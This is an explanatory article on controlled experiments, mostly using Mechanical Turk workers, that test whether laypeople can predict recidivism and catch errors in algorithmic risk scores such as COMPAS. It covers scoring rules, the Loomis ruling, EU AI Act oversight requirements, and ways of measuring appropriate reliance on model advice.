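# Can laypeople catch errors in algorithmic risk predictions? What controlled experiments show

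## What do these experiments ask people to do, and why?

A risk assessment is a statistical model that estimates the probability of an adverse outcome, such as a defendant's rearrest or a loan default. Courts, lenders and public agencies use the resulting risk scores as advice, and the person making the decision can depart from a score that looks wrong. Since about 2018, researchers have run controlled experiments, most of them online, to test whether ordinary people can recognize and correct wrong scores.

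A single round in one of these experiments takes under a minute. The participant reads a short profile of a real defendant, for example a 29-year-old man arrested for a drug offence who has three earlier arrests, one conviction and one missed court date. The participant also sees an algorithm's estimate of his risk, such as 40%. The participant then estimates how likely the man is to commit a crime or fail to appear in court if he is released before trial, using a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

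In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave this task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker assessed 25 defendants. Later experiments reused much of the set-up.

### Where the score comes from

Green and Chen produced their scores by training a model on past cases with recorded outcomes. They started with US Department of Justice data on 151,461 felony defendants, drawn from court records in 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties and covering arrests between 1990 and 2009. They kept the 47,141 defendants who were released before trial and recorded as Black or white. They had to exclude people jailed until trial because those people had no opportunity to miss a court date, so nobody can check a prediction about what they would have done. Of the released defendants, 29.8% violated the terms of their release by being arrested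 again, missing a court date or both.

The model used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions and any previous failure to appear. Green and Chen built it with gradient boosted trees, a method that adds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the model on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They rounded its estimates to the nearest 10% to match the scale participants used. They left race and gender out of the model, as developers of such tools commonly do, but included both in the profiles because a judge would see them.

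This model is small by present standards, but so are the tools used in courtrooms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on criminal risk assessment and concludes that most instruments in use still rest on older actuarial statistics, in which researchers choose the form of the equation in advance. It found only one use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The core experiments date from 2018 to 2021, but in this respect, at least, they are still largely current.

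### How accurate such a score is

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of how good a risk assessment is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

Researchers usually report a model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen defendant who violated the terms of release a higher risk score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Green and Chen's model reached 0.67, so it ranks about one such pair in three the wrong way round. That is typical of the field, so people who oversee these scores have many mistakes to look for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

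A false positive is a case that the model marks as high risk but that turns out well. Counting false positives requires a threshold, because the model produces a probability and somebody has to decide where "high risk" begins. Green and Chen used 50%, so the man with a score of 40% counts as low risk. At a threshold of 35%, he would count as high risk, and as a false positive if he then kept to the terms of his release. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives but misses fewer of the people who go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as a normative question that data cannot settle.

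A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 40 of every 100 defendants with a score of 40% violate the terms of release. Green and Chen found that their model was well calibrated for both Black and white defendants at every score from 10% to 60%, the full range it produced.

A well-calibrated model can still have unequal error rates. At the 50% threshold, the same model had a false positive rate of 7.0% for Black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants. In the records, 33.1% of released Black defendants and 25.6% of released white defendants had a violation, and a well-calibrated model's scores reflect that difference. A larger share of Black defendants therefore receive high scores, including a larger share of those who then had no violation.

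### How the payment works

Participants have little reason to think hard about a stranger's case, so experimenters pay them for accuracy. Green and Chen paid $2 for taking part and up to $2 more based on the Brier score. In these experiments, the Brier score is 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for none, so higher scores are better. If a defendant commits no violation, a prediction of 0% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75 (1 − 0.5²), and 100% scores 0.

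The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Say a participant privately believes that a defendant's risk is 30%. Four possible answers would earn the following:

| Answer | Score if no violation | Score if violation | Average the participant should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Participants can expect the highest score when they report the risk they actually believe, whatever that is. Someone who believes the risk is *q* and answers *p* can expect a score of 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If the payment fell in proportion to the gap between answer and outcome, participants who believed the risk was below 50% would do best to answer 0%, and those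 who believed it was above 50% would do best to answer 100%. Researchers would then learn little more than which side of 50% each belief lay on. Green and Chen explained the principle in a tutorial and included a question on it in a comprehension test.

The range of Brier scores that matters here is narrow. A participant who answers 50% every time scores 0.75 without using any information about the defendants. In Green and Chen's sample, where 29.8% of defendants committed a violation, a constant answer of 30% would score about 0.79. The model averaged 0.807 on the cases that participants saw. Each prediction paid at most 8 cents, so over 25 predictions the model's average score would have earned about 11 cents more than a constant 50%. The payment scheme encourages participants to report their honest estimates, but they lose little money if they answer carelessly.

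### The common design

Green and Chen drew 500 defendants from their test cases and showed each participant a random 25 of them. They randomly assigned participants to a control group, which saw only the profiles, or a treatment group, which also saw the risk score. Each defendant received about 14 predictions from each group. Because assignment was random and both groups judged the same defendants, any systematic gap between their predictions must come from the score. Of the 601 workers who finished, Green and Chen dropped those who failed an attention check or needed more than three attempts at the comprehension test, which left 554 people and 13,850 predictions.

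Green and Chen randomised people rather than cases, so their control group never saw a score. This avoids a problem with many evaluations of decision aids. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), these evaluations often randomise cases, so that some files come with a score and others don't, and the same person may handle both. That design assumes that a score on one file doesn't affect the decision on the next. But people tend to keep to a consistent policy, and a judge who sees scores on half the files may start to treat the other half differently. The comparison then doesn't clearly show what would happen if the court adopted the tool for every case.

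Some experiments instead ask people to make their own prediction before any score appears. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), each participant assessed 50 defendants this way. In one version, the score then appeared every time, and the participant could revise the first answer or keep it. This lets researchers compare the same person's predictions before and after seeing the score.

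Most of the cases in this literature come from three sets of records. The first is the Justice Department's felony data. The second is from Broward County, Florida, where officials scored defendants with COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. Green and Chen relate that the news organisation ProPublica analysed those scores in 2016 and found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate for white defendants. The third is past loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Green and Chen extended their design to lending in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). According to their summary in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), participants read a loan applicant's profile and predicted the chance of default, and some also saw the estimate of a model trained on the lender's historical data.

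In all three, the outcome is on record, so researchers can check every prediction against it. The records also limit what participants can know. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts a model uses from facts that only a person in the room can notice, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. Such unrecorded facts are a natural reason to let a person overrule a score. Green and Chen's profiles contain almost none of them, since participants received the model's five inputs plus race and gender. Their experiment therefore tests whether people can weigh much the same facts better than the model does in particular cases. It leaves out whatever a judge might learn in the courtroom, as well as the fatigue and misleading impressions that can make a judge's predictions worse.

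### What the law expects of the person

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether judges in that state may consult a risk score at sentencing. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge referred to it when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not verify the score's accuracy because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score relies on data about groups, which he said denied him an individualised sentence, and that it takes gender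 into account.

The court rejected the challenge but attached conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, including that the method is proprietary, that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. The court had in mind the Broward County analysis of 10,000 defendants, which Northpointe disputes.

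The Wisconsin Supreme Court said these cautions would enable judges to assess a score's accuracy and give it appropriate weight. It also expected judges to exercise discretion over each individual score, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that do not fit the other facts. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections predicted that its staff would disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. Experiments can check whether people behave as expected, and researchers have since tested the Loomis warning itself on participants. Green and Chen raised a more basic objection, asking why judges should see the score at all if it may influence neither whether someone is imprisoned nor how severe the sentence is.

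The European Union has put a similar expectation into Article 14 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition current to 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. They must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. The European Commission lists systems that assist judicial authorities among the high-risk uses, and a sentencing score seems to fit that description. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the awareness requirement for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing how a system's design and context of use cause the bias.

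As of December 2026, Article 14 of the EU AI Act has been enacted but does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the administration of justice. For AI in products already covered by EU product rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

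### Why researchers test laypeople

Researchers recruit Mechanical Turk workers because the same experiment is hard to arrange in a courtroom. These workers are not the people Wisconsin's judges and Europe's legislators had in mind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does draw on a randomised trial of a pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, at real bail hearings. But a court has to consent to such a trial, and a judge's decision partly determines which outcomes researchers can observe. That trial also had no condition in which the algorithm decided alone, which makes the tool's own performance harder to establish.

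Running the experiments online largely removes these obstacles. Green and Chen collected all their predictions within a week in June 2018, paying participants an average of $3.54 each, or roughly $2,000 in total. To assign participants at random, they needed only an ethics review and the approval of the archive that held the data. With several hundred participants, researchers can detect differences of a few hundredths in the Brier score, which are large enough to matter on so narrow a scale. They could hardly detect such differences with a panel of a dozen judges.

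These experiments sacrifice some realism. Judges have more expertise than online workers and usually know more about the tool they are using, and a session of about 20 minutes cannot show how a person's use of the scores changes over months. Green and Chen say such experiments can help diagnose problems that could arise in practice but cannot replace on-site evaluation.

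## How well do laypeople predict without an algorithm?

A person can correct a wrong risk score only if they have their own sense of how risky the defendant is. Researchers measure how accurate that sense is by showing people defendants' profiles without the scores. The best-known study is *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared online workers' predictions with those of COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case.

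### The first comparison with COMPAS

Dressel and Farid took 1,000 defendants from the Broward County records and recruited 400 workers on Mechanical Turk. Mallari, Tan and colleagues later repeated the procedure and describe it in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020). Each worker read 50 profiles, and 20 workers judged each defendant. A profile gave the defendant's age and sex, the current charge and its seriousness, the number of earlier convictions, and any juvenile charges. The worker answered yes or no to whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years, then saw whether the answer was correct and their own accuracy so far. Workers earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% right.

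On average, the workers predicted 62% of cases correctly, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. In this sample, 48% of defendants had a new arrest within two years, so answering "no" every time would have been right in 52% of cases. With the profiles, the average worker was therefore about ten percentage points more accurate than that. Mallari and colleagues reran the experiment with new workers and found an accuracy of 61.7%.

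*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019), a reanalysis of the same data, found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Bansak takes this spread as a warning against relying on any single person, but much of it is probably luck. Even if everyone were equally skilled, chance would spread most people's accuracy over 50 cases between about 48% and 76%.

Accuracy rose to 67% when Dressel and Farid took the majority answer of the 20 workers who had judged each defendant, and this pooled result made headlines. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes it as statistically the same as COMPAS's accuracy, and contrasts the workers' seven facts with the tool's 137. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, disputes the figure of 137. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of those items record a defendant's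 needs and play no part in the risk prediction. A second group of workers, who were also told each defendant's race, reached a pooled accuracy of 66.5%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

Pooled accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge predicts, because a judge decides alone. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS was more accurate than individual workers by a statistically significant margin, which Dressel and Farid played down. Several of these critics have spent their careers developing and studying risk assessments, though they report no ties to COMPAS. The data support them on this point, but the margin is about three percentage points.

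Workers who did not know the defendants' race still wrongly predicted new arrests more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Mallari and colleagues recalculated the original error rates and found that, among defendants who had no new arrest, these workers had predicted one for 46.7% of Black defendants and 31.1% of white defendants. Unaided people can therefore produce the same kind of gap that ProPublica criticised in COMPAS.

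### Why pooled answers do better

Each worker's answer reflects the facts in the profile but also personal quirks, such as a lapse of attention or a harsh view of drug offences. A majority vote tends to cancel these quirks because they differ between workers, but it cannot cancel a mistake that most workers make.

If each answer had a 62% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of 20 people would be right about 86% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The actual crowd was right only 67% of the time, so the workers must have misjudged many of the same defendants. For example, most people would expect a young man with a long record to offend again, so if he doesn't, the majority will be wrong too.

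The crowd shared many of its mistakes with COMPAS too. According to Dartmouth, the two agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Wherever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right, because the only possible answers were yes and no. Combining this with the two accuracy figures gives the following breakdown of the 1,000 defendants:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd right | 507 | 163 |
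| Crowd wrong | 145 | 185 |

COMPAS made 348 mistakes, and the crowd gave the right answer in fewer than half of those cases. Someone who overruled COMPAS each time the crowd disagreed would have been right only 53% of the time, so even the combined judgment of 20 people was a weak guide to when COMPAS was wrong. These workers never saw the COMPAS predictions, so the table does not show how they would have used them.

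Pooled votes are also poor estimates of probability. Bansak treated the share of workers who answered "yes" as the crowd's estimate of a defendant's risk and compared it with two statistical models that used the same seven facts. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.760, barely above the 0.75 for always answering 50%, while the models scored between about 0.78 and 0.80. The crowd's shares were too extreme. For example, if 19 of 20 workers each think a new arrest is slightly more likely than not, the share is 95%, even though none of them is nearly that sure. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities.

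### When the algorithm pulls ahead

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the original experiment because they suspected its conditions had favoured people. They varied whether participants learned the outcome after each case, how common the outcome was, and how much information each profile contained. Across four sets of records, 645 Mechanical Turk workers made 50 predictions each. They gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers and earned a bonus based on the Brier score. To calculate accuracy, Lin and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of reoffending.

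Two of the experiments used the same 1,000 Broward County defendants. Participants predicted any new arrest in one experiment and a new arrest for a violent crime in the other. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, a share called the base rate. The last column below gives the accuracy of a simple statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted to the facts in the profiles.

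| Outcome | Always answering "no" | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest (base rate 48%) | 52% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent arrest (base rate 11%) | 89% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row closely matches Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people who received no feedback were 29 percentage points less accurate than the algorithms. They made 40 mistakes per 100 defendants. At most 11 of those could have been violent reoffenders they missed, so at least 29 were people they wrongly expected to be arrested for violence. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate, but people often neglect base rates when judging a vivid individual case. Feedback corrected much of this error. Participants predicted fewer violent arrests as they saw case after case end without one. The figures with feedback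 come from each participant's last ten cases, after most of that learning had taken place.

The gap in the second row makes participants seem to know less about individual defendants than they do. COMPAS did no better there than always answering "no". A participant who overestimates everyone's risk by the same amount will have poor accuracy but can still tell which of two defendants is riskier, which is what AUC measures. With short profiles and no feedback, participants generally ranked defendants about as well as a statistical model that used the same few facts.

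Laypeople fell behind a statistical model at ranking people by risk when the profiles were longer. Lin and colleagues studied two groups of people under supervision or on probation who had scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk assessment. They added ten facts from the LSI-R to some profiles, such as details of employment, education and drug use. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but barely changed the participants'. In the group on probation, 9% later went back to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those people, compared with 74% for the LSI-R's riskiest half and 80% for the model's. A random half would include 50%. In the other group, the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

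Other experiments without feedback also report low accuracy. Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, also used the Broward County records, but showed each participant equal numbers of Black and white defendants, with the same reoffending rate in both groups. Half the participants were Black and half were white. Participants' predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, although error rates differed less between Black and white defendants. The study both removed the feedback and changed the mix of cases, so its result cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy was due to the lack of feedback.

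Lin and colleagues assigned feedback at random and found that it raised accuracy on Dressel and Farid's original task by two points, from 62% to 64%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from Lin and Biswas that Dressel and Farid's workers probably did well only because they got immediate feedback, which seems too strong for that task. Feedback mattered far more when the outcome was rare. When about half the defendants reoffend, people who lean towards neither answer don't overestimate reoffending overall, so feedback has no such bias to correct.

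A later experiment fits this reading. Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, tested seven versions of the task on more than 1,800 people, using both Biswas's balanced profiles and Dressel and Farid's original ones. Close to half the defendants in each set had reoffended. Median accuracy stayed below 60% in every version, and showing participants the true outcome after each case made no significant difference.

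Accuracy figures from these experiments are not strictly comparable with Dressel and Farid's, because Lin, Duan and their colleagues converted participants' probability estimates into yes-or-no predictions using a 50% cutoff. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) asked participants for both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and found that people often predict an arrest for someone whose risk they put well below 50%. A direct yes-or-no question might therefore have produced even more false alarms about violent crime.

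### Why nobody predicts well

On the original Broward County task, very different methods were about equally accurate. The commercial product COMPAS was right 65% of the time, the crowd 67%, and Lin and colleagues' simple model 68%. Bansak also tried gradient boosted trees, the more flexible method that Green and Chen used, and got between 66% and 71%. The most likely explanation for these similar results is that a few facts about a person's past are of limited use in predicting the next two years.

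Results from other places look similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, and a second review found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in sentencing, in studies of more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violent offending.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers want to know who commits another crime, but they usually have records only of new arrests or convictions. Many crimes go unreported, and the chance of arrest depends partly on where the police patrol. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, notes that policing is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, which affects who is arrested again for low-level offences. If a man commits a burglary and nobody catches him, a participant who correctly predicted that he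 would reoffend still loses money.

Bansak asks whether reoffending is inherently hard to predict or whether researchers have not yet collected the right facts. In Lin's experiment with longer profiles, the statistical model's ranking improved when it had more facts, which suggests that missing facts explain part of the problem. Even so, this model placed a fifth of the people on probation who went back to prison in the lower-risk half of the group. Dressel told Scientific American that 65% to 70% accuracy is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail, even if people are less accurate.

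### Whether short profiles flatter people

Holsinger and colleagues argue that Dressel and Farid's experiment gave their workers an advantage. Nearly every fact in the profiles is an established predictor of reoffending, so the experimenters had already picked out what matters. A real case file mixes these facts with victim statements, family history, finances and much else that may be irrelevant or misleading. Earlier research had found that people predict violence better with a checklist of relevant factors than without one, and a seven-fact profile works much like a checklist. Holsinger and colleagues add that feedback after every case gave the workers the equivalent of years of experience, while judges seldom learn how their decisions turned out.

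Dressel and Farid replied in Scientific American that the workers needed feedback to make the comparison fair. Farid said that judges, prosecutors and parole boards learn about defendants over many years, while a worker on Mechanical Turk may start with no such knowledge. But experience improves people's predictions only if they find out whether they were right, and Lin and colleagues agree with Holsinger that courts seldom provide such feedback.

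None of these experiments directly tested how a messy file affects predictions. The ten facts that Lin and colleagues added were all relevant to risk and consistent with one another, and they did not make participants' predictions worse. Lin and colleagues call for further experiments with irrelevant or distracting material. It is plausible that real files would lower people's accuracy, but that claim rests on other research.

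People may also predict less well from short profiles because these leave out unrecorded facts that could give a person an advantage over a model. Fogliato and colleagues note that the arguments of the defence and the prosecution are among the facts left out. Lin's experiments with longer profiles can't show whether such facts would help, because those profiles contained only facts that a model could use too. The results do suggest that laypeople don't automatically predict better when they know more.

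Online workers may not try very hard. In Fogliato's experiment, the median time per case was 10 seconds. To test whether more thought would help, Duan and colleagues made some participants spend at least 15 more seconds on each defendant before giving a final answer. Those participants became less likely to predict reoffending when the profiles were balanced, but they were not significantly more accurate.

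## What counts as catching an error, and how is it measured?

Researchers who test whether people catch a model's errors use "error" to mean two different things, only one of which people can catch.

### Bad luck and faulty forecasts

Suppose a model gives ten defendants a 30% risk of violating the terms of their release, and three of them do. The forecasts were sound, even though anyone who took 30% to mean that a defendant would comply was wrong three times. Nobody working from the same facts could have known which three would violate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two loan applicants with identical details. The model predicts that both will repay, but one defaults, so a lender who follows both predictions is right once and wrong once on the same information.

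A forecast is faulty when it departs from the risk that the available facts support. The cause may be a data error. For example, a clerk types 11 prior arrests instead of 1, and a man whose real record supports a risk of 20% gets a score of 60%. The model may also handle an unusual case badly. Fok and Weld mention a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. People can catch such faults if they can see the signs.

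Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, similarly distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If all of a model's errors are random, people should follow the model whenever it is more accurate than they are on average, and ignore it otherwise. Judging each case separately can only help if some of the errors are systematic.

Suppose a participant sees a sound risk score of 30% and raises it to 50%. If the defendant then violates the terms of release, the participant's Brier score rises from 0.51 to 0.75, which looks like a good catch. If the defendant doesn't, it falls from 0.91 to 0.75. Since the chance of a violation is only 30%, the change lowers the participant's Brier score by 0.04 on average. With the mistyped record, lowering the risk score from 60% to 40% raises the Brier score by 0.12 on average.

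If the facts support a risk of *q* and a participant moves the score *s* by an amount *d*, the expected gain is 2*d*(*q* − *s*) − *d*². When the score is sound, *q* equals *s*, so any adjustment loses *d*² on average. When the score is faulty, an adjustment in the right direction helps on average if it is less than twice the difference between *q* and *s*.

A single outcome therefore can't show whether an override was wise. Luck evens out over many cases, so if people's adjustments reliably improve the average Brier score, they must be detecting real faults. But most experiments have only recorded outcomes, and measures based on outcomes count both bad luck and real faults as errors. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 pieces of advice turn out wrong, 25 through bad luck and 5 through typing mistakes. A person who overrides only those five has caught every error that could be caught, yet has accepted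 83% of the wrong advice. Experimenters could avoid this problem by planting faulty scores and counting how many of them participants notice.

A well-calibrated model can still make faulty forecasts. If half the defendants with a score of 40% have a risk of 20% and the other half have a risk of 60%, the model is well calibrated, but someone who can tell the two halves apart can improve on its forecasts. Whether a score is faulty also depends on which facts are available, since a score that is sound given the five facts in a profile may be faulty given what a judge hears in court.

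### How far a score moves people

Influence, also called weight of advice, is the share of the distance between a person's own prediction and the risk score that the person moves after seeing the score:

influence = (aided prediction − unaided prediction) / (score − unaided prediction)

If a participant first predicts 20%, sees a score of 60% and revises the prediction to 30%, they have moved 10 of the 40 points, so the score's influence is 0.25. The influence is 0 if the participant ignores the score, 1 if they adopt it, negative if they move away from it, and undefined if their unaided prediction already matches it. It is also erratic when the unaided prediction is close to the score. For example, on a scale with ten-point steps, a participant who starts 10 points from the score can't move part of the way.

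If participants don't make their own prediction before seeing the score, researchers can use the control group's average prediction for the same defendant instead.

Influence doesn't measure either kind of error, because its formula doesn't include the outcome or the risk that the facts support. An influence of 0.25 is too low if the score of 60% was sound. If the score came from a typing mistake and the real risk was 20%, any influence above 0 is too high. To measure error detection with influence, researchers have to compare its values for faulty and sound scores.

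### Why less over-reliance can mean worse decisions

Many experiments replace the probability with yes-or-no advice, such as a prediction that a defendant will or won't be rearrested. The person either accepts the advice or overrides it by giving the opposite answer. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Error detection means following the model less often when it is wrong than when it is right.

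Take a model that is right in 70 of 100 cases, and three people who use it:

| Person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct after accepting | Correct after overriding | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 63 | 15 | 78 |

B over-relies less than A but gets eight fewer cases right. B's extra overrides correct six of the model's errors but change 14 of its right answers to wrong ones, because neither A nor B can tell right advice from wrong and most of the advice is right. Only C detects errors, and only C does better than the model alone.

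Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who can't tell a model's right advice from its wrong advice can never expect to beat any model that is right more than half the time. Their best policy is to accept all its advice. With the 70% model, their expected accuracy is 30% plus 0.4 times the share of advice they accept, which gives 62% for A and 54% for B.

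Anything that makes people more sceptical in general will therefore reduce over-reliance, as in a move from A to B, whether or not it helps them. *Evaluating interventions for appropriate reliance on large language models* seems to be a real example. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each of the three interventions in that experiment reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve people's ability to rely on the right answers.

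The opposite shift can also mislead. A common summary measure, appropriate reliance, is the share of cases in which people accept right advice or override wrong advice. It rises from 54% to 62% if B starts behaving like A, although neither detects any errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of this kind by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

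### How good the overrides have to be

Error detection alone isn't enough to beat the model. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *w* the share of wrong advice that a person overrides, and *r* the share of right advice that the person overrides. The person is correct after accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice, so the final accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

This is higher than *a* only if the errors corrected, (1 − *a*)*w*, outnumber the right answers spoiled, *ar*. Rearranging gives the rule:

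*w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the person must override wrong advice at more than 2.33 times the rate of right advice. C overrides 50% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, a ratio of 5. The ratio for A and B is 1. Equivalently, more than half of a person's overrides must be correct, and 15 of C's 22 overrides are.

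The requirement rises with the model's accuracy, to 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. With the same habits, C would raise an 80% model's accuracy to 82% but lower a 90% model's to 86%. People who improve a mediocre model's predictions can therefore do harm when a better model replaces it, even if their judgment is as good as before.

Dressel and Farid's pooled crowd narrowly passed this test. It disagreed with COMPAS 2.1 times as often when COMPAS was wrong as when it was right, and the required ratio was 1.9.

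Unlucky errors make the rule harder to satisfy. Suppose a person using the earlier model, with its 25 unlucky errors and 5 typing mistakes, catches all five mistakes but also overrides some of the other 95 pieces of advice. Nobody can tell the unlucky cases from the rest, so the person overrides right and wrong advice among those 95 at the same rate. If that rate is above 11%, the person makes more errors than the model, despite catching every error that anyone could catch.

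The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A court that considers it worse to jail a harmless person than to release someone who reoffends would have to weight the two mistakes differently, and might accept lower accuracy to reduce wrongful detentions.

### What researchers mean by appropriate reliance

Researchers usually say that people should rely on a model "appropriately", but they don't agree on how to measure this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Another ten used a method from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which also considers the person's first answer. The other two examined whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance,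 but only eight reported under-reliance. An over-reliance figure alone can't distinguish B's general scepticism from C's ability to detect errors.

Schemmer and colleagues object that the traditional view blames advice for mistakes it didn't cause. If a participant expects a defendant to reoffend, the model agrees and the defendant stays out of trouble, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although the participant would have been wrong anyway. They therefore ask people to answer before and after seeing the advice, and count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. They report two rates:

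- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the advice is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the advice is wrong.

Ideally both would be 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues accept that random errors put this out of reach.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who received the model's advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. This means that when they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that participants could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that they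 could. Participants mostly kept their first answer whether the model was right or wrong, which produces high self-reliance even without any ability to judge the advice.

The choice of cases also made overriding look safer than it would normally be. The model was right about 86% of reviews, but the experimenters picked a set in which it was right only half the time, so that participants would see enough wrong advice. To beat the model on ordinary reviews, participants would have had to override wrong advice at more than 6.1 times the rate they overrode right advice. On the selected set, any ratio above 1 was enough. If participants' first answers were about equally accurate whether the model's advice was right or wrong, they overrode roughly 40% of the wrong advice and 31% of the right advice, a ratio of 1.3. On ordinary reviews, the same override rates would have cut accuracy from 86% to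 about 65%.

Fok and Weld raise an objection that applies to both methods. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the model, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. They propose judging reliance by strategy instead of outcome. By their definition, people rely appropriately if they accept advice when the model can be expected to do better than they would, given what they could know at the time. Accepting a reasonable forecast that turns out to be wrong would then not count as a mistake. However, it is hard to determine what someone should have expected in each case.

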